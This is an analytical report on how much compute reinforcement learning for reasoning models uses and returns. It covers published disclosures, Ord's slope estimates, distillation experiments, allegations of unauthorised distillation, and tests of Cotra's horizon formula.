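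OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. When it released o3 the following April, OpenAI (2025) said it had added an order of magnitude "in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". Inference-time reasoning is the reasoning a finished model does when answering. The training compute almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning alone, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. On OpenAI's chart, the earliest version of o1 scores about 25% on AIME with about 10,000 times less training compute than o3, which would be very unlikely if the compute shown included pretraining.

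xAI made the largest claim of 2025. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". A chart in its launch video showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that Grok 4 received ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as Grok 3. xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed that it was also ten times as much as any rival model had received, according to R&D World. Outsiders can't check the second claim, because xAI's rivals keep their totals secret.

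Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that every developer was still spending little on reinforcement learning. He said that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to increase spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. He didn't link these sums to particular models. Google doesn't seem to have given a comparable figure.

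The most specific statement from 2026 is in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*. It says that the company scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. If nearly all of that post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning for Composer 1 had already used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining.

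OpenAI's newer announcements are vaguer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the September 2026 model to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, but doesn't give the compute for any of them. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's largest training run used more than 100,000 GPUs, without a breakdown. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release and said its "largest planned frontier RL run" was on hold, but didn't give the run's size.

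None of these statements gives an average episode length, a number of episodes or the cost of failed runs. Failed runs could be the largest omission. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final runs of released models. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These shares cover all kinds of training, so they don't show how much compute went to failed reinforcement-learning runs.

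### How Ord reads OpenAI's charts

With so few numbers available, the most detailed outside estimate relies on measuring published graphs. Ord's October 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, starts with two graphs from the launch of o1. One plots accuracy on AIME against the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer. The horizontal axes are logarithmic and originally had no numbers, but Ord later found a labelled version confirming that each covers a hundredfold range. He then added a chart from the launch of o3, which uses a different version of AIME.

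| What increases | Range of compute | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for answering, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100 times |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | about 4,300 times |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | about 7,400 times |

The last column extends each line at a constant slope. Ord rounds the slope for reinforcement learning to half the slope for answering, so the same gain takes four tenfold increases (a factor of 10,000) instead of two (a factor of 100). The unrounded readings give a somewhat smaller factor for reinforcement learning, but it is still in the thousands.

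If the rule is right, ten times as much reinforcement learning should be worth about √10, or 3.2, times as much thinking. On another of OpenAI's charts, o3 did match o1 with about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 also matched o3 with about a third as many, and Ord suggests GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that increase, so this second comparison applies the rule without testing it.

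Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer thinking useful. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, which probably shares its base. At equal answer lengths, the reasoning model was only slightly better. But it could make good use of answers about 30 times as long, which adds about 44 points at 30 points per tenfold increase in length. Unlike training, which the developer pays for once, the longer answers cost money every time the model is used.

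Early increases in reinforcement learning were still cheap because they started from almost nothing. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining. Ord estimates that matching the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, and he expected cheap scaling to end after another tenfold or hundredfold increase.

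### Whether longer episodes explain the slope

Ord connects the poor returns with his argument about bits per episode, but the disadvantage he describes would have to grow during training to make the curve less steep. If it were constant, so that every score took 10,000 times as much compute, the whole curve would move right by four factors of ten on a logarithmic axis, and each further tenfold increase in compute would add as many points as before.

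Answers that grow longer during training would have that effect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, for example, grew by roughly one token per update for most of its training. If length is proportional to the number of updates completed, total tokens grow with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many updates. If accuracy rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in updates, it rises by that amount once, not twice as it would if length stayed constant, which halves the slope. More generally, if length grows as the number of updates to the power k, the slope is divided by k + 1.

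Ord measured the same halving relative to inference, but the match may be a coincidence. Longer answers would fully explain his result only if training with episodes of constant length improved scores as quickly as longer thinking does, and it's impossible to tell from OpenAI's charts whether that's true. Ord's gap with pretraining is also larger. He equates a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning with a hundredfold increase in pretraining, so reinforcement learning needs three times as many tenfold increases. Lengthening answers at R1-Zero's rate would explain a factor of two and leave a factor of 1.5 unexplained.

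Under this explanation, each update uses the same number of episodes as before, and they cost more only because they are longer. A shallow curve like this is therefore expected if cost rises in proportion to length, and it does not support the quadratic rule.

Other causes could flatten the curve. A model that trains repeatedly on a limited set of problems may learn features of those problems that don't help on a test, and rewards carry less information as the pass rate approaches 100%. New and harder problems reduce both effects, but developers may have put little effort into finding such problems while compute for this stage was cheap.

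Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains come largely with longer chains of thought, but calls the scaling data thin. Ord had to read slopes from a few points on charts whose details OpenAI withheld. Slopes also depend on the algorithm, and in one study at much lower compute, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling Ord's slope would reduce his factor of 10,000 to 100. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to use compute efficiently while reinforcement learning was a small part of the budget, and that methods and training tasks have probably improved considerably since.

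That improvement is plausible, but Epoch AI doesn't have a newer curve from a leading developer to measure it. xAI claims to have made its training six times as compute-efficient for Grok 4. If that gain is constant, it wouldn't make the curve steeper, because a constant advantage or disadvantage shifts the curve without changing its slope.

Newer models can also reach the same score with fewer output tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Epoch AI found that reaching about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. If training episodes shorten in the same way, developers could train on harder tasks without a matching increase in episode length.

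### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long reinforcement learning compute could keep growing tenfold every few months. It expected this compute to catch up, perhaps within a year, with the largest total training budgets, which at the time exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole.

The forecast assumed that reasoning training was probably less than three orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs. Epoch AI had estimated two examples at above 10²³ FLOP, and both estimates now look too high. Its figure for DeepSeek-R1 was about a hundred times too large, for the reasons described earlier. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, it converted 140,000 H100-hours into about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming that the GPUs ran at 30% of their peak speed. At the 1% to 2% implied by DeepSeek's run, the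 total would be only 5 × 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP. Measured in FLOP, the reasoning training for both models was at least four orders of magnitude behind the largest runs.

Benchmark scores did not help in estimating the compute of other models. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, for example, was first trained on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. It then did well on benchmarks after about 46,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, which took less than 10²⁰ FLOP.

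By the developers' own accounts, the forecast's timing was nevertheless about right. xAI claimed in July 2025 that its reinforcement learning compute matched pretraining, and Cursor reported in February 2026 that its own exceeded pretraining. But xAI didn't specify whether it was comparing arithmetic or GPU time. If its reinforcement learning ran as inefficiently as DeepSeek's, equal GPU time would mean at most a tenth as much arithmetic. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to parity but hadn't reached it. None of these companies has disclosed absolute totals, so outsiders can't tell whether growth has since slowed to fourfold a year.

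Ord's expectation that reinforcement learning would soon stop producing gains for little compute is also hard to test. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, compared with 83.0% for OpenAI's previous leading model, but OpenAI credits pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, so the gain doesn't measure returns to reinforcement learning alone. The earlier step from o1 to GPT-5 would better isolate those returns if SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* is right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base. On Ord's account, however, those gains came while reinforcement learning still took little compute.

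### What a tenfold increase can pay for

Suppose o1 and o3 have the same base model and need the same compute per token. Several combinations would then explain the tenfold increase in training compute:

- OpenAI used the same number of episodes and made each one ten times as long, as Cotra's formula would predict for tasks ten times as long.
- It used ten times as many episodes of the same length, in which case length had nothing to do with the increase.
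- It used about 3.2 times as many episodes, each about 3.2 times as long. This would fit the quadratic rule, but also a proportional rule combined with extra training for some other purpose.

The experiments with higher test budgets showed that a model can think for longer in use than it did in most of its training episodes, so OpenAI's reference to ten times as much inference-time reasoning does not necessarily favour the first combination.

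Even a full count of episodes wouldn't settle the question, because Cotra's rule assumes equal performance and o3 outperformed o1. By Ord's reading, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about 15 points on the same kind of mathematics problem, so o3's higher score could account for all the additional compute.

Developers have also trained on more kinds of tasks. xAI expanded its data from mainly mathematics and coding to many more domains. If each domain took a million episodes of 10,000 tokens, going from two domains to twenty would multiply compute by ten without changing the length of an episode or the number needed per domain. Epoch AI notes that much of the effort since o3 has gone into applying reinforcement learning to new domains rather than extending it in the old ones.

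Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it trained the model with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2. It also selected and created harder tasks during the run because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones. Higher spending on such a run could reflect more varied, harder or longer tasks.

Cursor gives direct evidence that length makes learning harder. It says that credit assignment is becoming more difficult because episodes can now span hundreds of thousands of tokens. For example, an agent may try to use a tool that doesn't exist, receive an error message and then make hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake barely affects the final reward. To correct this, Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and sees how it changes the model's token probabilities. It then trains the model, without the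 hint, towards those probabilities for that turn only. This corrects the mistake with information from a single episode, whereas it might take a great many episodes to detect the mistake from the final reward.

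## Comparisons of distillation with direct reinforcement learning

Cursor's hints train a model towards the token probabilities that the same model produces when it has extra information. More often, a student model learns from the token probabilities or worked solutions of a stronger teacher model, which is called distillation. Distillation gives the student a target at every token, so the student could learn a long task with a very short effective horizon. But the teacher first had to learn the skill, usually through reinforcement learning.

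### Two ways to learn from a teacher

In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes complete episodes and the student learns to predict each token in them, as in pretraining. As in other imitation learning, an early mistake can take the student into situations that the teacher never demonstrated, and the problem is worst in long episodes.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the episode and the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, uses this score:

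penalty = log(student's probability for the token) − log(teacher's probability for it)

If the student gave a token a probability of 40% and the teacher 4%, the penalty is 2.3. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher 60%, the penalty is −1.1, which acts as a reward. The trainer uses the negative of the penalty as the token's advantage and takes an ordinary policy-gradient step. The average penalty over the student's choices is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's.

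In one example, a student model with 4 billion parameters was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began misleading phrases, but not the wrong answer, which was predictable from the text before it. A pass-or-fail reward would have penalised every token equally.

Thinking Machines Lab also set the discount rate to zero, so each token gets credit only for its own score. In Hilton and colleagues' formula, this is a horizon of one step, which removes the noise from imperfect credit assignment. The trainer doesn't need complete episodes, because the teacher can score an unfinished one. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) uses this to train on only the beginnings of solutions. Full episodes still require generating many tokens.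 The same study limited full on-policy distillation of an 8-billion-parameter model to 60 updates, with a budget of seven days on eight A100s, or 1,344 GPU-hours.

### DeepSeek's comparison

*DeepSeek-R1* compares off-policy distillation with direct reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B. For the direct run, DeepSeek trained the base model on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 updates of 512 episodes each, or at least 5.1 million episodes. For the distilled version, it fine-tuned the same base model on 804,745 examples it had prepared while training R1, and used no reinforcement learning.

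| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, and the student trained on them two or three times, for a total of 9 to 13 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek didn't publish the average episode length of the direct run. If it was 4,000 tokens, the figure for most of R1-Zero's training, the direct run took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, two or three times as much. The difference in GPU time was probably much larger. If the fine-tuning ran at 30% of peak speed and the direct run at the 1% to 2% implied by R1-Zero, distillation took about 2,000 GPU-hours and direct training around 100,000. Most of the difference in GPU time would then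 come from not having to generate episodes.

The comparison favours distillation because it leaves out the compute the teacher required. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to create its supervised data, sampling several responses to each reasoning prompt and keeping only correct ones. It also had to train the model that wrote them. Still, more than 5 million episodes of trial and error did not lead the smaller model to the methods its larger teacher had already found.

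DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B directly with reinforcement learning. This model was released before o1, so its pretraining text couldn't have included solutions by reasoning models. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. The 7-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 scored 55.5%, although it started from a newer base model.

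### Both methods from the same checkpoint

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a comparison that starts both methods from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, a saved version of a model, which had already gone through off-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces the results:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | – |
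| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, distillation cost $3,600, excluding the teacher's training, and gave the student a higher score than reinforcement learning did for about $36,000. Qwen's developers also found that distillation increased the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, so it did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

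Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the saving from on-policy distillation. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with solutions by QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, after which the model scored 60% on the 2024 AIME. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates. The company extrapolated that reaching 70% by training on more such solutions instead would have taken about 2 million prompts, but it did not test this.

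It estimates that the on-policy stage took one-ninth of the compute of the additional fine-tuning if the teacher's solutions already existed, and about one-thirtieth if someone had to generate them. These ratios leave out training on the first 400,000 prompts, which both routes share. With that stage included, the totals are about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for the on-policy route and 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for the route with additional fine-tuning, a ratio of about four.

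A further experiment removed most of the differences between teacher and student by starting both from the same base model. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy. The copy matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than ten updates. Because it could also learn from shorter episodes and smaller batches, the company estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning.

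The student had the same architecture and starting knowledge as its teacher, so the large saving must come mainly from the denser signal and from having the solution method already available. Thinking Machines Lab interprets the result to mean that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and that passing the strategy on afterwards takes little compute. On that view, long episodes add a lot of compute mainly for the first model that has to discover what works. But the experiment didn't vary the length of the task, so it can't show whether the saving grows with episode length.

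### How much data a student needs

The company repeated this last experiment with a single mathematics prompt. The student wrote 256 answers to it in each of 20 updates, or 5,120 in total, and roughly matched the teacher's score on the 2024 AIME. Wang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning run on one problem used about 2 million episodes. The models and the sizes of the gains differ, so the roughly 400-fold difference in episodes is only suggestive, but it is consistent with each episode providing far more information when a teacher scores every token.

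Off-policy distillation has steeply diminishing returns. In the company's runs on OpenThoughts-3, a public set of reasoning prompts and solutions, scores rose quickly over the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts and then in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts. The company extrapolated that raising the score from 60% to 70% would take five times as much data. A student can therefore learn much of the teacher's style of reasoning from a small set of solutions, but needs a large set to approach the teacher's accuracy.

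### Agent episodes

Agents are a harder test of distillation because their actions change what they see next. *TurnOPD* (2026) points out that a student's early actions therefore change the situations in which the teacher has to score it. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) adds that early errors can lead to situations where the teacher's judgement is less reliable.

*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) measured this drift. The teacher assigned lower and lower probability to the student's text as an episode went on, and longer training didn't fix this. The paper proposes having the teacher take some of the turns early in training, then gradually handing them all over to the student.

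*ATOD* (2026) seems to conflict with this finding. It reports larger differences between the two models' log-probabilities in early turns than in late ones. Both findings can be right if the student also becomes less certain late in an episode. Both models then assign low probability to the student's text, and the difference between their log-probabilities, which is the training signal, shrinks.

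Foster and colleagues showed that imitation need not require more data at longer horizons, but their guarantee assumes that the learner can copy the expert exactly. A student with 1.7 billion parameters usually can't copy a teacher with 32 billion exactly, so the guarantee doesn't cover this case.

*Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) used models of those sizes on three simulated agent tasks (household chores, shopping and science experiments). Where the teacher and student disagree strongly, its method lets the teacher act briefly and then checks how the student continues. This improved results by an average of 16.6 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. The gain suggests that scoring each token by itself misses where an action leads, which is important in long episodes. Checking the continuation recovers some of that information but lengthens the feedback loop again.

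The costs of running environments and waiting for tools also remain.

### Merging specialist teachers

Several developers now train separate specialists, for example in mathematics, coding and web search, and use them as teachers to combine their skills in one model through on-policy distillation. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve, each trained with supervised training and large-scale reinforcement learning, into a model with 250 billion parameters.

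The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on an earlier Xiaomi model than the ones described above, compares the merged model with its best teacher on each test:

| Test | Student before merging | Best teacher | Student afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
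| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student matched its teachers in mathematics and programming and came close in software repair. On BrowseComp, which can require long searches, it closed only about a third of the gap with its teacher. This could mean that skill in long tasks is harder to transfer, but it is one result, and the teacher for that test was trained with supervised learning, not reinforcement learning.

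Merging can reduce the compute spent on long episodes because only the specialists that need them have to train on them. Solar Open 2 sends each prompt to just one teacher, so adding teachers doesn't increase the amount of scoring. The developer still has to train every specialist.

### Sharing the cost of one long run

Suppose a reinforcement-learning run on long tasks costs R and produces a teacher, which then trains n students at a cost of D each. The cost per student is

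R/n + D

If R is 100,000 GPU-hours, about the size of R1-Zero's run, and D is 1,800, as in Qwen's comparison, distilling one student takes 101,800 GPU-hours, distilling ten takes 11,800 each, and distilling a hundred takes 2,800 each. Training each student directly for 17,920 GPU-hours would use fewer GPU-hours for up to six students, though it gave a lower score in Qwen's test. DeepSeek distilled six models from R1, so R1's $294,000 training cost comes to $49,000 per model, compared with about $4,000 to fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter student by the estimate above.

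Sharing R among students reduces the compute per student but doesn't necessarily change how that compute grows with episode length. If tasks become ten times as long and both R and D rise tenfold, the compute per student also rises tenfold. If R rises a hundredfold, as under the quadratic rule, and D only tenfold, the compute for each of a hundred students rises from 2,800 to 118,000 GPU-hours, of which 100,000 is that student's share of R.

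The first developer whose model masters a skill has no teacher to distill it from, so it has to pay R in full. It can recover the expense by distilling smaller models for its customers, but the largest model still costs just as much to train. Followers benefit most, because they may pay only D if they have access to a finished teacher.

Distillation can reduce the reinforcement learning that a frontier model needs by passing on skills from an older model. Qwen's largest models, for example, were trained on solutions written by QwQ-32B before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on the 2024 AIME from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 updates, using 3,995 problems. R1-Zero's run took 10,400 updates, though the updates aren't equivalent because Qwen used large batches of undisclosed size. A developer that distills its older models needs long-episode training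 only for the skills they lacked. The savings accumulate across generations, and the resources used in the newest run understate the total used to develop the skill.

### Limits and missing costs

On-policy distillation alone does not reward a student for outperforming its teacher. The penalty for differing from the teacher averages zero when the two models match, even on problems that both get wrong. A student can score slightly higher than its teacher, as MiMo-V2-Flash did on some tests, but large gains need another training signal. One option, which the survey attributes to MiMo, is to combine the teacher's scores with rewards for correct results. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing abilities may require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

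A teacher with a higher score doesn't always help the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that distillation succeeds only if the two models have compatible patterns of thinking and the teacher has abilities beyond what the student has already seen in training.

Distillation is also limited by the text it trains on. On-policy distillation can only adjust text that the student sometimes writes, so Thinking Machines Lab usually begins with supervised training, which can make new text more likely. Off-policy distillation depends on what its examples contain. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were almost all single-turn, and DeepSeek warns that this may limit R1's ability in longer conversations. A student trained on them would have learned little about acting over dozens of turns.

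Published budgets also tend to leave out part of the teacher's compute. Thinking Machines Lab estimated that just scoring the student's episodes with a 32-billion-parameter teacher took as much arithmetic as generating them and training the student, although it takes less GPU time because the teacher doesn't generate text. In some of the runs in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), the teachers occupied one of three machines. Changes to the training system in the same paper cut the time per update from 888 to 266 seconds, so part of a reported difference in GPU-hours between two methods may come from software rather than the methods.

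### Copying without permission

If distillation saves as much as these experiments suggest, access to a rival's model should be very valuable. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies obtained such access on a large scale. It says that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms of service:

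| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |

Outsiders can't verify the figures. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these companies and cites the campaigns in support of US export controls on chips. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation within a longer dispute over what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar claim to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

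Most of the alleged exchanges concerned agents and coding, where distillation could save a lot of compute because successful episodes are long and hard to find by trial and error. Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. However, an episode can contain many exchanges. If an agent's episode took 40, 13 million exchanges would amount to about 325,000 episodes, fewer than half the number of examples in DeepSeek's own distillation set.

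Ordinary on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token, which a company may not get if it can only use the teacher through a chat service. The company can still train on the teacher's finished answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed answers and to grade answers against set criteria, which would provide rewards for reinforcement learning. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a way to learn long tasks from teachers whose probabilities are hidden.

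Distillation can also happen unintentionally. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately add synthetic data in the final phase of pretraining. Even R1-Zero, which had no supervised reasoning examples, may therefore have benefited from other developers' models, and its budget includes no cost for this.

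## Reported totals set against the prediction

DeepSeek published enough about R1-Zero to test Cotra's formula with real numbers. Her term K × P^α gives the number of data points that a model with P parameters needs. R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses only some of its parameters for each token, so there are two possible values of P:

- 37 billion active parameters: 1,700 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰)^0.8 ≈ 4.8 × 10¹¹ data points
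- 671 billion parameters in total: 1,700 × (6.71 × 10¹¹)^0.8 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹² data points

Pretraining used about 15 trillion tokens. If each token is a data point, that is 3 to 31 times as many as the formula predicts. Reinforcement learning used 5.3 million episodes, and the formula predicts 90,000 to 930,000 times as many. R1-Zero's episodes cost $202,000 in total, or about 4 cents each. At that price, the number the formula predicts would have cost $19 billion to $190 billion.

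The same gap appears in a recent agent run. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports training on AppWorld for 259,200 episodes, which averaged 42.5 turns and about 11,000 generated tokens each. The run took about 2,690 GPU-hours. Even for a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts 27 billion data points, about 100,000 times the number of episodes used.

Cotra's constants therefore don't fit reinforcement learning on a pretrained model, although cost could still be proportional to episode length.

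### The average horizon of a whole training run

Cotra's formula for mixed horizons can treat pretraining and reinforcement learning as one run. Pretraining supplies 1.5 × 10¹³ data points of one token each, and reinforcement learning supplies 5.3 × 10⁶ data points of one episode each. At 10,000 tokens per episode, about twice the estimated average, the effective horizon is

(1.5 × 10¹³ × 1 + 5.3 × 10⁶ × 10⁴) / (1.5 × 10¹³ + 5.3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.004 tokens

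Even if every episode had filled the final cap of 65,536 tokens, the average would be only 1.02. The amount above 1 is almost exactly the ratio of reinforcement-learning tokens to pretraining tokens, so the average stays below 2 as long as there are fewer reinforcement-learning tokens than pretraining tokens.

The H in Cotra's formula should be weighted by data points, because multiplying it by the number of data points then gives the total number of tokens. However, this weighting reveals little about how the money was spent. Reinforcement learning used about 0.5% of the arithmetic, at 10,000 tokens per episode, so weighting by arithmetic gives an H of about 50 tokens. It accounted for about 3% of the cost, so weighting by cost gives roughly 330 tokens. The table repeats the calculation for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an agent model for which reinforcement learning took a larger share of the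 cost.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Data points according to the formula (active parameters) | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 5.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Pretraining tokens | 15 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Episodes | 5.3 million | at least 750,000 |
| Tokens per episode | 10,000 (assumed) | 110,000 to 150,000 |
| Average horizon, weighted by data points | 1.004 tokens | 1.003 to 1.004 tokens |
| Average horizon, weighted by arithmetic | about 50 tokens | 400 to 740 tokens |
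| Average horizon, weighted by cost | about 330 tokens | 16,000 to 22,000 tokens |

The last two rows for MiMo are rough, since they assume that the run ended after 30 updates and that pretraining cost as much per FLOP as DeepSeek's. Still, the choice of weighting affects the result far more than these uncertainties do. The two models have the same horizon when weighted by data points, but MiMo's is 50 to 70 times as long when weighted by cost. That is about an hour or more of subjective time, which is in Cotra's medium band.

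If reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, with episodes of 100,000 tokens, the average episode length across both would still be only about 1.75 tokens when weighted by data points. Weighted by compute, it would be 50,000 tokens, or about three subjective hours. Cursor says its post-training has already used more compute than pretraining.

The averages support the view that short-horizon training dominates. The opposite view requires 1% to 10% of the data to come from long-horizon behaviour, which for DeepSeek-V3 would have meant at least 150 billion long episodes. R1-Zero used one episode for every 2.8 million pretraining tokens. Cotra thought reducing effective horizons to a few subjective minutes would be more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. In early 2025, R1-Zero already had a horizon of only about a minute, even weighted by cost, although it was far from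 the transformative model she had in mind.

But the mixture formula couldn't have predicted any of this, because it takes the number of long episodes as an input, and that is the number a forecaster would want to know.

### Does reinforcement learning create skills or draw them out?

R1-Zero may have needed so few episodes because DeepSeek-V3 could already do most of what the rewards encouraged. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems not in its reinforcement-learning data.

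| Updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on a single attempt, but the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one when each had 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in several model families and in programming and visual problems. On the 2024 AIME, the untrained model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the untrained model's results. The researchers read its correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and 24 of the 25 problems had at least one answer with valid reasoning.

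If a correct solution already turns up once in 256 attempts, a trainer needs hundreds of attempts to find it rather than billions. Cotra's formula would give R1-Zero's 5.3 million data points if P were about 23,000 instead of the model's 37 billion active parameters. The change that reinforcement learning makes may really be that small, since Morris and colleagues improved a model's performance in mathematics by training only 13 parameters.

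In 2020, Cotra suggested a related idea, that the size of the human genome, about 750 million bytes, might limit how many of the data points need a long horizon. She used one data point per byte in a similar calculation for mice. The same ratio would give 750 million long episodes for humans, about 140 times as many as R1-Zero used. She was somewhat sceptical of the idea because it seemed to imply that meta-learning should already have produced better results.

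Several later studies dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. Yue and colleagues trained on only 2,000 problems, so 450 updates of 128 prompts went through the set about 29 times. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), this kind of overtraining lowers pass@256 whether or not the model has learned anything new. The study followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable while others stopped being solvable, so the total concealed the gains. When training used only problems that the starting model had failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above its starting level. (Eight failures don't make a problem unsolvable. A model that succeeds 5% of the time fails eight times in a row two times out of three.)

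Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give the clearest evidence of a new strategy. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to simplify logical circuits. After training, 16 attempts were enough for the model to find valid short solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before. What it learned also worked on a type of circuit that had never required it during training. In models they pretrained themselves, however, new strategies emerged only if pretraining had already organised basic skills into usable procedures.

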